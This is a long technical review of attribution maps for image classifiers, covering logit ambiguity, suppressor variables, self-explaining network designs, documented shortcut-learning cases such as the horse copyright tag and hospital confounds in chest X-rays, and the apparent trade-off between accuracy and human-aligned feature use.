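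*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) is about features that carry the same information. Suppose a and b are two such features, and two equally accurate networks rely on one each. A faithful ranking must put a first for one network and b first for the other, so no ranking can be both faithful and the same for both networks unless it leaves the order of a and b open. The paper reports that proof-checking software verified the result. This confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that a given pair of image classifiers satisfies them. Measuring feature alignment may require rankings that differ between networks, since the maps of two smile detectors should differ if one relies on the mouth and the other on the nose.

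### The ambiguity of logits

Some ambiguity arises even if the classifier's probabilities are known for every possible image. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function g of the image x to every logit z_i. The probabilities stay the same, because the extra factor cancels in the softmax function:

exp(z_i + g) / Σ_j exp(z_j + g) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

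Adding the same function g of the image to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged, but it adds the gradient of g to the gradient of each logit. Suppose g is 10 times the brightness of a pixel in the corner. If the logits were 3, 1 and 0 and the corner pixel has a brightness of 0.5, they become 8, 6 and 5. The class probabilities are still about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, but every logit now has a large gradient at that pixel. Since g can be any function, a logit gradient doesn't by itself show which pixels affect the classification.

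Gradients of the probabilities remove this ambiguity:

∂p_i / ∂x = p_i × (∂z_i / ∂x − Σ_j p_j ∂z_j / ∂x)

The gradient of g appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so adding g doesn't change the result. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) gives an example in which altering a network strongly distorted its logit maps but left its predictions and probability maps unchanged. Adding g doesn't change the difference between two logits either, and using this difference avoids the very small gradients that occur when a probability is close to 1. It also suits specific comparisons, such as why the classifier chose "husky" over "wolf".

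The repair works only when two networks output identical probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that gradients of the training loss, which depends on the probabilities, can differ greatly between networks even when the losses are nearly equal. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(10,000t) to a score changes it by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by up to 10.

Ordinary training doesn't deliberately add an arbitrary g, and the logit gradients of ordinary networks often highlight recognisable objects. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because the logits also contain an implicit, imperfect description of what images of each class look like. In their experiments, the gradient maps improved when training made this description more realistic and worsened when training made it less realistic. In the main experiment, the training that improved the maps lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100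 from 78.0% to 72.2%, although they report smaller drops with other settings.

If Srinivas and Fleuret are right, a logit map may match a human mask for the wrong reason. It could highlight a husky's fur because fur is typical of pictures of huskies, even if the network distinguishes huskies from wolves by the snow. They find the same weakness in deletion tests that track the logit, and recommend tracking the probability or the accuracy instead.

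### Influential pixels that say nothing about the class

A classifier may have good reason to use pixels that are unrelated to the class. Suppose pixel 1 records a signal s, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, plus a variable amount of light n. Pixel 2 lies on a blank wall and records only the light. Subtracting pixel 2 from pixel 1 recovers the signal exactly:

| Signal s | Light n | Pixel 1 (s + n) | Pixel 2 (n) | Pixel 1 − pixel 2 |
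|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

Pixel 2 has the same values for both classes, so it can't predict the class by itself, but without it a classifier would confuse a strong signal with bright light. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. The best classifier gives the two pixels weights of 1 and −1, so a gradient map that ignores signs shows them as equally influential. If an annotator marked only pixel 1, half the influence would fall outside the mask, so a perfect classifier would look badly misaligned.

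Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a more general case in which the noise in the two pixels has a correlation c and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. The best weights then have the ratio

w₂ / w₁ = −c σ₁ / σ₂

With c = 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the suppressor's weight is slightly larger than the informative pixel's, and in other cases it can be more than twice as large. Keeping only the most influential pixels therefore doesn't reliably exclude the suppressor. Wilming and colleagues show that gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and the usual form of SHAP all attribute some influence to the suppressor. So does pixel flipping, a form of the deletion test.

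In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) add relevance propagation to the list, citing a proof by Kindermans and colleagues. They conclude that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the class. They argue that people assume this association when they use a map to judge a classifier, look for new scientific knowledge or choose what to change in the world. If the highlighted features lack it, a doctor might reject a sound classifier because it responds to healthy tissue.

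Some methods do give the suppressor a score of zero. One, Pattern, uses the covariance between each pixel and the classifier's output. In the example, the output is s, which has a covariance of 1 with pixel 1 and 0 with pixel 2. But a third pixel that copied s would also have a covariance of 1, even if the classifier ignored it. Pattern therefore identifies pixels that carry information about the output, which aren't always the pixels the classifier used.

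Requiring each feature to be statistically associated with the class is also too strict when features are informative only in combination. Suppose each of two pixels is black or white at random, and the class depends on whether they match. Neither pixel alone helps predict the class, but both together determine it. *cc-Shapley* (2026), which treats suppressors as a problem of causal structure, likewise notes that interactions can create information that no single variable has. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes assigning influence to groups of features, which would suit this case better than scoring each pixel separately.

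Suppressors also complicate the test of altering an image. If someone dims the lamp before taking the photograph, both pixels change and the classifier's score stays the same. If someone paints over pixel 2 in the finished photograph, the score changes. The second test shows that the calculation uses pixel 2, but the classifier's answer still doesn't depend on the lighting.

An influential region outside the mask may be a suppressor rather than a shortcut. *Feature salience* (2026) notes that a classifier might use a watermark to remove unwanted variation even if the watermark doesn't predict the class. A shortcut may fail as soon as it no longer accompanies the class. With a suppressor, the classifier still recovers the signal if the light stops varying, since n is then 0, but it makes errors if the suppressor's link to the other pixels breaks, for instance when a shadow falls only on the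 wall. To tell the two apart, one can train a second classifier on the suspicious region alone. If it does better than chance on new images, the region predicts the class and may be a shortcut.

It is unclear how often suppressors affect real maps. Wilming and colleagues prove their results for a linear classifier with two features, and they don't expect real suppressors to be perfectly unrelated to the class. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports the effect for many methods in simulated data, but says the size of the effect in practice is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between fields. Lighting is a plausible suppressor in photographs. Healthy tissue is a plausible one in medical scans if the classifier uses it to judge what is normal for the patient. An expert might use the tissue in the same way without marking it as relevant.

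### Networks that calculate their own maps

One response to these problems is to build a network whose score is, by construction, a sum of contributions from the pixels. For an ordinary ReLU network, one can write the scores for a particular image x as W(x)x + b(x), where W(x) is a table of weights that depends on the image. The term b(x) doesn't belong to any pixel. *B-cos Networks* (2022) introduced a design without this term. It replaces the usual neuron with

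output = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) × ŵᵀx

Here ŵ is the neuron's weight list w scaled to length 1, and cos(x, w) measures how closely the input points in the same direction as the weights. With B = 1, this is an ordinary linear neuron. With B = 2 and an input of length 1, a cosine of 0.9 gives an output of 0.81, and a cosine of 0.5 gives 0.25. Training therefore favours weights that resemble the inputs they respond to. Stacking such neurons still gives a score of the form W(x)x, so each pixel's contribution is its value times its weight, and the contributions add up to the score. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which applies the design to networks for graphs, notes that the weights of a ReLU network don't generally resemble the input.

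Early conversions of large networks to this design lost a lot of accuracy. *ALign Once to Explain*, a method for vision transformers, trains a B-cos network to reproduce an existing network's internal features. The table shows the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on those features, along with scores on the image-grid test, where an uninformative map would get about 25%.

| Original network | ImageNet accuracy: original | Earlier B-cos conversion | New B-cos version | Grid score: original, with relevance propagation | New B-cos version |
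|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained with labels | 81.2% | 77.7% | 81.1% | 55.8% | 82.5% |
| SigLIP2, trained on images and text | 84.2% | 75.1% | 83.8% | 54.4% | 81.0% |
| DINOv3, trained on images alone | 84.4% | 73.6% | 84.0% | 62.0% | 82.7% |

Classification accuracy is almost the same as the original's, but the typical error in estimating distances in a photograph was about 23% higher than with the original DINOv3. The grid scores compare different networks as well as different maps. Several other attribution methods also scored much better on the B-cos network, so part of the improvement comes from the network itself. In a deletion test on SigLIP2, LIME maps of the original network did best. In a survey, 41 online workers preferred the B-cos maps to five alternatives, which is evidence of plausibility.

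On chest X-rays, the built-in maps of B-cos networks matched annotations poorly. In one comparison in *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025), their average IoU was 1.6%, rising to 2.8% and 4.6% in two modified versions, while Grad-CAM on an ordinary network reached 15.6%. A built-in map therefore won't necessarily produce a high alignment score, but because IoU favours smooth regions, the difference doesn't show that the B-cos maps are less faithful.

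A built-in map can also have the limitations described earlier. A B-cos network's contributions add up to its score, so they are complete with a baseline of zero. If such a network computed f₂, it would represent the score at t = 1 as a weight of 1 times an input of 1, although the slope there is −2. Haufe and colleagues add that even simple linear models give weight to suppressors.

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, set a stricter standard that they call explanatory alignment. It concerns the match between an explanation and the network's calculation, not the match with human judgement. The network itself must produce the attributions, and its last step must combine them with understandable features in a simple way. B-cos networks don't meet this standard, because the weights W(x) only appear when one combines all the layers into a single calculation.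 Lobet and Chiaromonte's own design, PiNets, ends with an explicit sum over the pixels x_i:

score = a + b × Σ_i π_i(x) x_i

The coefficients π_i(x) form the map, and the constants a and b set the scale. In a test of finding triangles among other shapes, one version was highly accurate, but its maps located the triangles hardly better than chance. This is possible because each coefficient can depend on the whole image. A network could detect a triangle on the left and assign the entire contribution to a pixel in the right corner. The map would show exactly which terms made up the sum, but not where the evidence came from.

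Other versions, with a final stage designed to preserve positions, located the triangles much better. With a well-chosen threshold, these versions matched Grad-CAM only when Lobet and Chiaromonte added further techniques, such as averaging several networks. To check whether the highlighted pixels were enough for the prediction, Lobet and Chiaromonte multiplied each image by its map and ran the network again. Accuracy fell less for PiNets than for an ordinary network with Grad-CAM, and especially little when training had penalised differences between the first and second maps. That training also accustomed the network to filtered images, so part of the improvement may reflect a lower missingness bias.

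## Which accurate classifiers were found to rely on the wrong pixels?

Researchers have found accurate classifiers that identified horses by a photographer's tag, pneumonia by which hospital took the X-ray, and COVID-19 by markers on the X-ray. Attribution maps led researchers to suspect this in some of these cases, but the convincing evidence came from editing the images or testing the classifier on images from other sources. In other cases, the maps are still the only evidence.

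### A tag on photographs of horses

Researchers often call this kind of failure Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, Hans relied on the subtle facial expressions of the people questioning him and couldn't answer when he couldn't see their faces.

The best-known case in image classification also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on the PASCAL VOC photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small local patterns as a list of numbers and passes the list to a linear classifier. They did almost equally well on horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for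 the Fisher vector classifier. Average precision is high when a classifier ranks the photographs with horses above the rest.

The network's relevance propagation map highlighted the horse and rider, but the other classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs have such a tag, which the benchmark's creators had not noticed.

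Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the images. When they removed the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's prediction stayed the same. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified it as a horse. They edited only a few pictures, but the Fisher vector classifier's average map for all horse photographs was also strongest along the bottom and in the lower left corner.

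The tag can't explain the whole score, because most of the horse photographs don't have one. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked for other strategies by using a program to group similar maps. Two groups showed the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. A third showed the horse and rider, and the fourth showed hurdles and other objects from riding competitions.

The same procedure exposed a shortcut in the neural network, which had looked sound on horses. People had missed this shortcut when they inspected the network's maps for all 20 classes. The network needs square images, so software had filled the missing strips by repeating the border pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes, these strips were mostly plain blue, and the network used them as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing how the software filled the strips strongly affected the output.

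### The hospital behind the X-ray

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana, partly because Mount Sinai's labels also counted reports that mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

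Knowing the hospital is enough for a high AUC on the combined images. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would correctly order a random pair, one with pneumonia and one without, 73% of the time and tie 25% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule. The rule can't separate X-rays from the same hospital, and the network's AUC within each hospital was only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH).

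A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence that the network relied on which hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained networks on groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. They kept the overall share of pneumonia at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between the two systems.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
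|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks' scores on X-rays from the hospitals they were trained on clearly rose as the hospital became a stronger predictor of pneumonia. The fall in their scores on X-rays from Indiana is less certain, because those X-rays include only 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence intervals are wide (0.552 to 0.730 for the lowest score).

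Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital system, to find out which parts of the image revealed it. The network was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its maps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians use to mark the patient's left or right side. The tokens were not necessary, though, because an average of 36 of the 49 regions in each NIH X-ray were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. If a pneumonia classifier picks up these traces of the hospital inside the lungs, its map could match a radiologist's outline even though the classifier relies on the hospital.

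*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a pneumonia classifier that relied on hospital markers rather than on the disease in the lungs. If this refers to the work of Zech and colleagues, it overstates their result, because the maps of the tokens came from a network that identified hospitals, not from a pneumonia classifier. The pneumonia classifier also used more than the hospital's identity, since it reached an AUC of 0.805 within Mount Sinai. It may have relied partly on the department, because pneumonia was more common among inpatients than emergency patients (41.1% against 32.8%), and a network could separate the two departments' X-rays perfectly because they used different scanners.

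### Markers and shoulders in COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of them had taken the positive images from one source and the negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) includes a study of this problem by DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee, first published in a journal in 2021. They rebuilt such a dataset and trained networks in the same way. The main network had an AUC of 0.99 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on images from other hospitals. With a different pair of training sources, AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70. Chance is 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing.

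Nine other designs showed a similar drop, including some made specifically for COVID-19. The team also considered whether the labels might mean different things in the two datasets, but counting an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it did not eliminate the drop.

Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, the edges of the image and the shoulders. A generative model trained to make negative X-rays look positive, and positive ones look negative, often changed the markers and the brightness of the borders as well as the lungs. The researchers then edited X-rays to test how the markers and the shoulders affected the network's output. The last column converts that output from log odds to probabilities.

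| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability of COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray given a marker from a negative one | 10.00 | 4.37 | From 99.995% to 98.8% |
| Negative X-ray given a marker from a positive one | −13.86 | −0.01 | From 0.0001% to 49.8% |
| Negative X-ray with the shoulders moved to the top corners | −11.24 | −4.77 | From 0.001% to 0.8% |

Any pasted patch makes an X-ray look unusual, so the researchers compared each edit with 1,000 edits that used random patches of the same size. The markers and shoulders had a larger effect than nearly all the random patches. Edits to a random sample of other X-rays showed the same pattern. But none of the three edits in the table moved the probability past 50%, so the networks probably relied on several clues at once.

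The evidence on image borders is less direct. DeGrave cites an earlier study in which networks stayed accurate when given only the borders of X-rays. This shows that the borders contain enough information, but not that a network given the whole image uses them. Cropping the X-rays to the central 75% to remove the text markers did not improve results at other hospitals. DeGrave attributes this to the networks switching to other shortcuts, perhaps the size of the heart's shadow or the texture of the image.

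Testing at another hospital can also miss a shortcut. In both datasets, a higher proportion of men than women had COVID-19, so a network that used the patient's sex to predict the disease would still gain accuracy on the other dataset. The researchers showed that the same type of network can learn to recognise sex accurately, which makes this shortcut possible but doesn't prove that the COVID-19 networks used it. Several teams that built the original systems had checked their networks with maps of only one to three X-rays and reported no shortcuts.

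### Smiles, hair colour and noses

Bang and colleagues deliberately created a shortcut using photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They kept only people with black or blond hair and chose the training photographs so that black hair went with smiling and blond hair with not smiling, at a ratio of 100 to 1. A ResNet-50 trained on these photographs was right on 93.6% of the test photographs, where the ratio was 10 to 1. Its accuracy fell to 66.2% on a balanced set, where hair colour gave no information about smiling. It was right for only 15% of one of the two rare groups and 47% of the other, but almost always right for the common groups.

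The most influential point on this network's Grad-CAM maps was never on the mouth. For a network trained on balanced photographs, it was on the mouth 26.3% of the time. Bang and colleagues treat this as a sign of bias, but one of their three smile detectors from the first section scored 0.2% for the mouth despite being trained on balanced photographs. A score near zero therefore can't distinguish a network that uses hair colour from one that uses another part of the face. The fall in accuracy on balanced photographs does confirm the reliance on hair colour.

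The maps are the only evidence that one of those three detectors relied on the mouth, another on the nose and the third on both. A simple test would be to cover the mouth or the nose and measure how each detector's score changes.

*UNBOX* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a classifier identifies daisies from the vegetation behind them. The method needs only the classifier's output probabilities. It revises a text prompt for an image generator until the classifier assigns the generated pictures a high probability for the class, then uses the pictures and the prompt to describe what the classifier responds to. The evidence for the daisy case is generated pictures and Grad-CAM maps. Replacing the background in real photographs of daisies would be a better test, because vegetation may raise the probability of "daisy" in generated pictures without being necessary in real ones.

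### Fifty pixels can be enough

In the cases above, people could recognise the irrelevant feature once someone pointed it out. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) searched for small sets of pixels that were enough for a network to classify an image confidently. They found that these pixels can mean nothing to people.

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A ResNet-18 trained on complete CIFAR-10 images classified 94.8% of images correctly from 5% of their pixels, or about 51 of 1,024, compared with 95.2% from the complete images. Four people who saw these fragments for 100 images were right 19.2% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed an average of 9% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence. These pixels were often outside the object, for example on the plate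 and table in a photograph of a pizza or in the sky around a traffic light.

Heavy masking alone doesn't explain the result, because the ResNet-18 did no better than guessing when the 5% of pixels were chosen at random. Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on only fragments. One reached 95.0% accuracy with the selected pixels and 51.3% with random ones. They conclude that the selected pixels contain real patterns that distinguish the classes in the benchmark.

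The 95.0% figure probably overstates how much information those pixels contain. The search used the complete image, even for test images, and chose pixels that supported the original network's answer. The positions of the chosen pixels can therefore reveal that answer, as the shape of the holes can in remove-and-retrain tests. Random pixels don't have this problem, and accuracy with them was still 51.3%, about five times that of guessing.

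A sufficient set of pixels also doesn't show which pixels the network relies on when it has the whole image. Fragments selected for one ResNet-18 gave another ResNet-18 an accuracy of only 25.8%. Two search procedures found different pixels for CIFAR-10, and one cluster at the bottom of the image resulted from how the search broke ties. The experiment shows that a network can be confident without anything people would recognise as the object, but many different sets of pixels may produce that confidence.

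### Medical and vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

Chest drains are a long-standing example in medicine. Doctors use them to treat pneumothorax, in which air collects around the lung, so a classifier can learn to recognise the treatment instead of the disease. DeGrave notes that comparisons between groups of patients have confirmed this in some classifiers. Zech and colleagues point out that such a classifier could miss patients in an emergency department who have not been treated yet. Testing it at other hospitals might not reveal the problem, because those hospitals use drains too.

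*Shaping &amp; Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) studies this shortcut with RAD-DINO, a foundation model for chest X-rays. A foundation model is a large network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. The procedure has three steps:

1. Split RAD-DINO's output into 12,288 features, of which only 64 are active at a time.
2. Keep the 120 features that best separate X-rays with pneumothorax from those without.
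3. Ask a language model to rate how spurious each feature is, without giving it any labels for drains.

In one version, the language model looks for tubes and drains. In another, it looks for any cue that isn't itself evidence of pneumothorax, so nobody has to suspect drains beforehand. The features it finds still need testing, because a feature that separates the two groups may have no effect on a classifier's answers. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) similarly notes that being able to identify the hospital or scanner from a foundation model's internal features doesn't prove that the model's predictions depend on it.

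Some medical shortcuts are harder to check against a human importance map. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists both visible shortcuts, such as surgical ink on skin, and cues that people can't easily see. Networks can infer a patient's sex, age or race from medical images and use it to predict a diagnosis. DeGrave describes a direct test for surgical ink in a skin cancer classifier approved for sale in Europe. Researchers compared the classifier's output before and after they marked the patient's skin, and found that it relied partly on the ink. An equivalent test for race would require changing a property that nobody can locate in the image.

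In vision-language models, the concern is that they name objects from the usual surroundings. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that this may happen even when the object is absent, and that overall error rates don't distinguish it from other mistakes. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) measures it by editing images:

reliance = P(wrong answer after a misleading edit) − P(wrong answer after a control edit)

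To test reliance on surroundings, the paper uses software to erase an object and fill the gap, leaving the things that usually appear with it. The misleading question is whether the erased object is present, and the control question is whether an unrelated object, also absent, is present. If a model wrongly reports an erased keyboard in 30% of pictures of desks and a giraffe in 5%, its reliance on the surroundings is the difference, 0.25. To test reliance on text, the paper pastes into the picture either a sentence saying the object is absent or a word naming an absent object. The controls use text that matches the picture.

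Subtracting the control removes errors that the model would make anyway. In two models, harmless edits changed the answers only about a tenth as much as erasing the object did, so the editing itself probably contributes little. However, erasing an object may leave its shadow or reflection behind, and a person could reasonably use these as evidence that the object was there.

### How common are these failures?

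DeGrave writes that the extent of the problem in medical imaging is unknown. Published cases don't show how often classifiers rely on shortcuts, because researchers choose which classifiers to investigate, and striking failures are more likely to be published than checks that find nothing. This selection makes shortcuts look more common than they are. But some cases also go undetected because, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* points out, ordinary test images often contain the same misleading clues as the training images.

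Counting cases within a study doesn't reveal how often classifiers rely on shortcuts. All ten network designs in the COVID-19 study did worse at other hospitals, but they learned from the same two datasets, so they are closer to one or two cases than to ten. In the pneumonia study, three of five comparisons found lower performance at another hospital, but such drops can come from differences in patients or labels as well as from shortcuts. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to choose classifiers at random from those in use, apply the same tests to each and publish all the results.

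## Do more accurate classifiers rely on more human-like pixels?

In comparisons of ImageNet networks, the most accurate networks match human importance maps less well than some earlier, less accurate ones. This pattern appears with more than one set of human maps, but its size depends on how researchers measure it, and most of the evidence comes from one group of collaborators.

### The comparison of 84 networks

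Fel and colleagues compared 84 networks with the ClickMe maps, in which players painted over the informative parts of a photograph. The networks included about 50 ordinary convolutional networks, 10 vision transformers and 13 networks trained to withstand noise or deliberate attacks. The researchers chose plain gradients as the attribution method because gradients work on every network design and have no settings to adjust.

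DenseNet121, an older convolutional network, had the highest feature alignment, at 38% of the noise ceiling. The ceiling is 0.66, so this is a rank correlation of about 0.25. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, was the most accurate at 85.8% but reached only 22% of the ceiling, a correlation of about 0.15. BagNet33, which classifies an image from small patches without using their arrangement, also reached 22% but was only 63.0% accurate.

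Only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher than the average ClickMe map, which mostly reflects the central position of objects. Fel and colleagues report this map as a comparison but don't subtract its contribution from each network's score. Part of the difference between two networks' scores could therefore come from how strongly their gradients are concentrated in the middle of the picture.

Fel and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between accuracy and alignment, because gains in accuracy beyond DenseNet121 have come with losses in alignment. They illustrate this with a Pareto frontier, the set of networks that no other network beats on both measures. Such a frontier always slopes downwards, because any network that is both less accurate and less aligned than another is excluded from it. Even if accuracy and alignment were unrelated, about five of 84 networks would form a descending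 frontier on average. The better evidence for a trade-off is that highly accurate networks such as ConvNeXt score far below DenseNet121 on alignment.

The trade-off describes the best alignment that existing networks achieve at each level of accuracy, and a new training method could change that. Lower accuracy doesn't necessarily bring better alignment, as BagNet33 shows.

Fel and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline. Networks may have surpassed people at the task by finding useful evidence that people miss, or they may have learned shortcuts in ImageNet. Both could be true, since the labels contain errors and the test photographs share many regularities with the training photographs.

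A third possible explanation is that the ClickMe maps leave out parts that people could also use, such as a dog's hind legs. A network that learned to use these parts as well might become more accurate and match the maps less well, without relying on the background. Scoring the same gradients against outlines of the whole object would help to distinguish this case from the use of shortcuts.

### A larger comparison in 2025

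*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) returned to the question with TIMM, a larger collection of networks covering about a decade of computer vision. It reports that 111 of these networks, or 30% (implying a total of about 370), matched human accuracy on a version of ImageNet that allows several correct labels per photograph. Four networks did better than people.

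An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had the highest feature alignment, and alignment fell sharply among more accurate networks. The 2022 study also found this decline, but it differed on which network was most aligned and how closely that network matched people.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution method | Plain gradients | Smoothed gradients |
| Most aligned network | DenseNet121 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
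| Its score | 38% of the noise ceiling | About 50% of the variance in human maps |

The two scores may not be on the same scale. The share of variance that one map explains in another is usually the square of their correlation. Squaring DenseNet121's 38% would give 14%, making the gap between the studies much larger than it looks. If the 2025 figure is instead a correlation divided by the ceiling, as in 2022, the gap is 12 points.

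Smoothing probably accounts for some of the increase, because it removes speckle that human maps don't contain, but it doesn't obviously explain why the top-scoring network changed. The 2022 comparison already included networks trained for robustness, and none scored above DenseNet121. The change could come from the particular networks, the smoothing or the scoring, and applying both attribution methods to the same networks would show which.

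Linsley and colleagues also found that alignment was related to both training data and training method among networks less accurate than the adversarially trained one, but not among more accurate ones. Adding more images from the internet therefore seems unlikely to reverse the decline alone.

They found a similar reversal in comparisons with the brain. In one, they used a network's internal activations to predict the responses of neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. The predictions improved as networks' accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, and then got worse. This comparison doesn't use attribution maps, so their faults can't explain the result. However, it measures how closely a network's activations resemble those of neurons (representational alignment), which doesn't show which pixels determine the network's answer.

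### Could the gradients be responsible?

Newer designs tend to be more accurate, and they may also have noisier gradients. If so, alignment would appear to fall as accuracy rises, even if all the networks relied on the same parts of the image. For a similar reason, Bang and colleagues warned against comparing gradient scores between transformers and convolutional networks.

A standard formula shows how large the effect could be. If the reliability of a map is the share of its variation that is not noise, then

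observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Suppose DenseNet121 and ConvNeXt both have a true alignment of 40%, but their gradient maps have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Their observed scores would be 38% and 22%, matching the published ones. These reliabilities are invented, and the formula is only approximate for rank correlations, but the example shows that noise alone could produce the whole gap.

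Fel and colleagues tested a version of this objection by shrinking the maps by factors of 4 and 16 before comparing them. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, so independent noise largely cancels out. In the example, averaging 4 × 4 pixel blocks would raise the reliabilities to about 0.99 and 0.87, and the scores to 40% and 37%, almost closing the gap. In the real comparison, the trade-off persisted at both scales, so independent noise in single pixels is unlikely to explain it.

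The check can't rule out errors that extend over larger areas. It also can't correct for gradients that vanish because the score has levelled off. If newer networks have this problem more often, their gradients will miss more of the evidence at every scale.

Fel and colleagues repeated the comparison with Clicktionary, in which the player's partner was another person. The trade-off appeared again, and networks that matched one set of human maps tended to match the other (correlation 0.77). This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the neural network used as the partner in ClickMe. But both comparisons use the same gradients, so their agreement is little evidence that the gradients are faithful.

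An experiment that compared people's and networks' accuracy on masked images, without using gradients, showed a similar trade-off. Networks' scores in that experiment correlated with their ClickMe scores (0.51), but not significantly with their Clicktionary scores (0.21). The three tests therefore don't all measure exactly the same property.

A vision transformer's gradient maps reached 28.7% of the ceiling, while its attention rollout maps had a correlation of 0.393 with the ClickMe maps. Even if the second figure is already a share of the ceiling, switching to rollout raised the transformer's score by over 10 points, from well below DenseNet121's gradient score to slightly above it. That change is large compared with the 16-point gap between DenseNet121 and ConvNeXt. It isn't a reason to prefer rollout, which ignores the chosen class and isn't available for DenseNet121.

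The decline persists with coarser maps, a second set of human maps, and smoothed rather than plain gradients. These checks make it unlikely that fine speckle produced the whole trend, but they all use some form of gradient. Removing regions from the image and measuring the change in score would be a more independent test, if it controlled for differences in how the networks respond to masked images. Tests by independent teams would also help, since Linsley and Serre worked on both the 2022 and 2025 studies.

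### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training exposes a network to small, deliberately harmful changes. For each training image x, software looks for the change δ that most increases the training loss L, with no pixel allowed to change by more than ε. The network then learns from the altered image. If ε is small, the loss it has to reduce is approximately

L(x) + ε × Σ_i |∂L/∂x_i|

The second term is the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradients over all pixels. Suppose one pixel on the object has a gradient of 3, and 100 background pixels have gradients of 0.1 each. The sum is 13, of which the background contributes 10. The network can therefore reduce this term a lot by becoming less sensitive to many weak clues in the background.

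This could plausibly be how adversarial training increases feature alignment, but it also makes the result hard to interpret, because the training affects the gradients that the researchers then use to measure alignment. The network may have stopped using the background, or it may have become insensitive to tiny changes there while still responding to large ones, such as replacing grass with snow. Replacing the whole background would distinguish these two possibilities.

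Fel reports a related result for 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can't change by more than the distance between two inputs:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖

He links the robustness of these networks to explanations that agree better with human reasoning. If one scores the match by rank correlation, the limit on the gradient's size can't directly cause the improvement, because dividing every value in a map by 10 leaves the ranks unchanged. The constraint must also change the gradient's pattern. As with adversarial training, though, a better pattern doesn't prove that the network uses different evidence.

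Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary photographs. A comparison that includes adversarially trained networks can therefore show a trade-off between accuracy and alignment partly because the training raises alignment and lowers accuracy, without either change causing the other.

### Between recognising images and modelling them

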